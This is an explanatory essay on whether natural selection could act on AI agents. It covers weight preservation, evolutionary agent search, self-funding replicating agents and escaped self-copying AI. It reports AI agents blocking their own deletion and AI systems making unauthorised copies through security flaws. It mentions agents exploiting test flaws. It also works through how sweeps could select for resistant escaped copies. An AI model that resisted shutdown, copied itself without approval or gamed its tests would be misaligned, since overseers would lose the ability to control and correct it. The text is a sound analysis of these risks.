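Withdrawing a model from use seldom destroys it. The developer can keep the weights and restore the model later, and people who have downloaded public weights can go on running them. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Retiring a model under such a policy is closer to deactivating it than to removing it permanently.

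The argument that permanent removal favours caution applies poorly to stored models because they can't die out. Storage keeps a lineage available, but the lineage doesn't spread unless someone runs the model or builds on it.

A promise to preserve a retired model's weights may affect the model's behaviour more than it affects selection. In the SurvAIval experiments, agents blocked their permanent deletion twice as often as they blocked a restricted mode that kept their data. If that result holds for retirement, a model told that its weights will be kept may resist retirement less, even though no population has evolved.

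### Evolutionary search over AI agents

Some developers deliberately use variation and selection to improve agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents. As Boudry describes it, the system picks an agent from the archive, has a language model create a new version, and tests that version on programming tasks. The tests include SWE-bench, in which agents fix software bugs, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. Producing a new version also takes programming, so agents that improve at programming can also get better at producing new versions.

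This system meets Lewontin's conditions. The agents differ in their code, new versions inherit most of it, and agents with better scores become parents more often. Boudry writes that Müller and colleagues see such systems as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry considers them a form of breeding, because humans wrote the tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. Those tests make fitness explicit in the sense used in the first section.

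The archive makes the system even less like Tierra, because an agent that is not chosen at first can still become a parent later, while Tierra's reaper deletes organisms permanently. An archived agent doesn't need a reserve and gains nothing by resisting deletion, so there is no obvious reason for the search to favour self-preservation. It could more easily favour agents that exploit flaws in the tests, as the programs in Avida and GenProg did.

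*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys a wider range of self-improving systems. These systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, become better at producing further changes. The studies do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement. Wen identifies the quality of feedback and independent testing as central constraints, and these matter just as much when a human breeder selects the systems.

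### Agents that pay for their own computing

Two projects, Spore.fun (studied by Hu and Rong in 2025) and Conway Research's Automaton (2026), are meant to have agents pay for their own computing and copy themselves. This would bring them closer to the simulations by combining the Energy Society's need to earn with the simulated market's inheritance.

An ability to copy doesn't guarantee that a lineage can support itself. If an agent spends all its surplus on offspring, then

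copies per lifetime = daily surplus × days of life / cost of starting a copy

Suppose an agent earns $2 a day more than it spends, runs for 30 days and needs $100 to start a copy. It leaves 0.6 copies on average, so its lineage dies out unless someone adds money, as the simulated market did. If it runs for 60 days, it leaves 1.2 copies and the lineage can grow.

The source of an agent's income affects what selection favours. If the money comes from people who enjoy the experiment, attracting publicity may matter more than doing useful work, and luck may matter more than either. An early investor who funds every copy would hide any differences in fitness.

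What an agent can pass on depends on where it runs. An agent that rents a commercial model can give its offspring new prompts, code and memories, but it can't change the model's parameters. The model's supplier can also cut off the whole lineage at once. An agent that runs on downloaded weights avoids this risk but still needs a computer, which normally belongs to someone. Even if such an agent paid for itself, it would not be feral if its owner could still stop it from copying.

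### If copying escaped human control

Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting security weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that neither ability evolved, but think both could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Evolution would also need variation that copies inherit. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread without such variation, which makes them a marginal case of natural selection.

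Both sides agree that a population of AI systems that copied themselves, varied and competed without supervision would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues add that incomplete attempts to destroy it would favour the variants hardest to destroy, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Suppose a million escaped copies multiply twentyfold between security sweeps. Each sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of a resistant variant, which starts with 100 copies. From one sweep to the next, the ordinary copies fall by 80% while the resistant ones double. After four sweeps, the population has dropped to about 3,200, and half of it is resistant. After ten, it has recovered to more than 100,000, nearly all resistant.

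Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be complete. In this example, a sweep would only have to delete more than 95% of every variant, because the survivors could then no longer replace the losses. But defenders would have to reach that level even against variants that did not exist when they designed the sweep. Ray avoided the problem by confining Tierra's organisms to a virtual computer.

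Boudry expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Security experts have fought computer viruses for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, and parasites and predators rarely wipe out their hosts or prey, though Boudry notes that humans drove several large animals to extinction. A comment on Boudry's essay adds that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them, so escaped AI systems might also remain fairly docile at first. These precedents are encouraging, but the worked example shows why the starting population is a poor guide to a later one.

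The two sides disagree more about the size of the threat than about policy. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that precaution can also cause harm, such as the air pollution that resulted from opposition to nuclear power. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

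### What evidence would show natural selection?

A regulator would need to know when selection on AI systems was starting to differ from breeding. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" with measurable thresholds, which would cover the whole system around a model as well as the model's abilities. The table applies this idea to the conditions the simulations assume.

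| Condition | Does it hold now? | What would show a change |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited differences between systems | Yes | Records of which prompts, code and parameters each version received |
| Unequal copying | Yes, mostly by human choice | Counts of copies and descendants for each variant |
| Copying without human approval | In tests | Unauthorised copies that keep producing further copies |
| Income that covers upkeep and offspring | Unproven | Lineages that grow after outside funding stops |
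| Many generations of small inherited changes | In research systems with human-written tests | Family trees that lengthen without human-written tests |
| Permanent removal at zero resources | Rarely | Lineages that disappear with no stored copy |

Selection in Lewontin's minimal sense already acts on AI systems, because people copy some of them more than others. The ecosystem scenario also requires AI systems to keep reproducing without human approval. It doesn't require permanent removal, since a variant can spread just by copying faster, but permanent removal would make strategies for avoiding ruin more valuable.

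Growth in the number of agents would not by itself show that selfish traits were spreading, because the agents might all be identical or one lineage might have had a wealthy backer. To test for selection, researchers could start matched groups of agents in a contained environment with the same model, tools and starting money, but different inherited instructions about whether to accept shutdown. If the agents that resisted shutdown left more descendants across many runs, and the difference vanished in a neutral control, selection would be favouring resistance in that environment. To test whether this happens elsewhere, researchers would need records of ancestry and funding from agents in real use.
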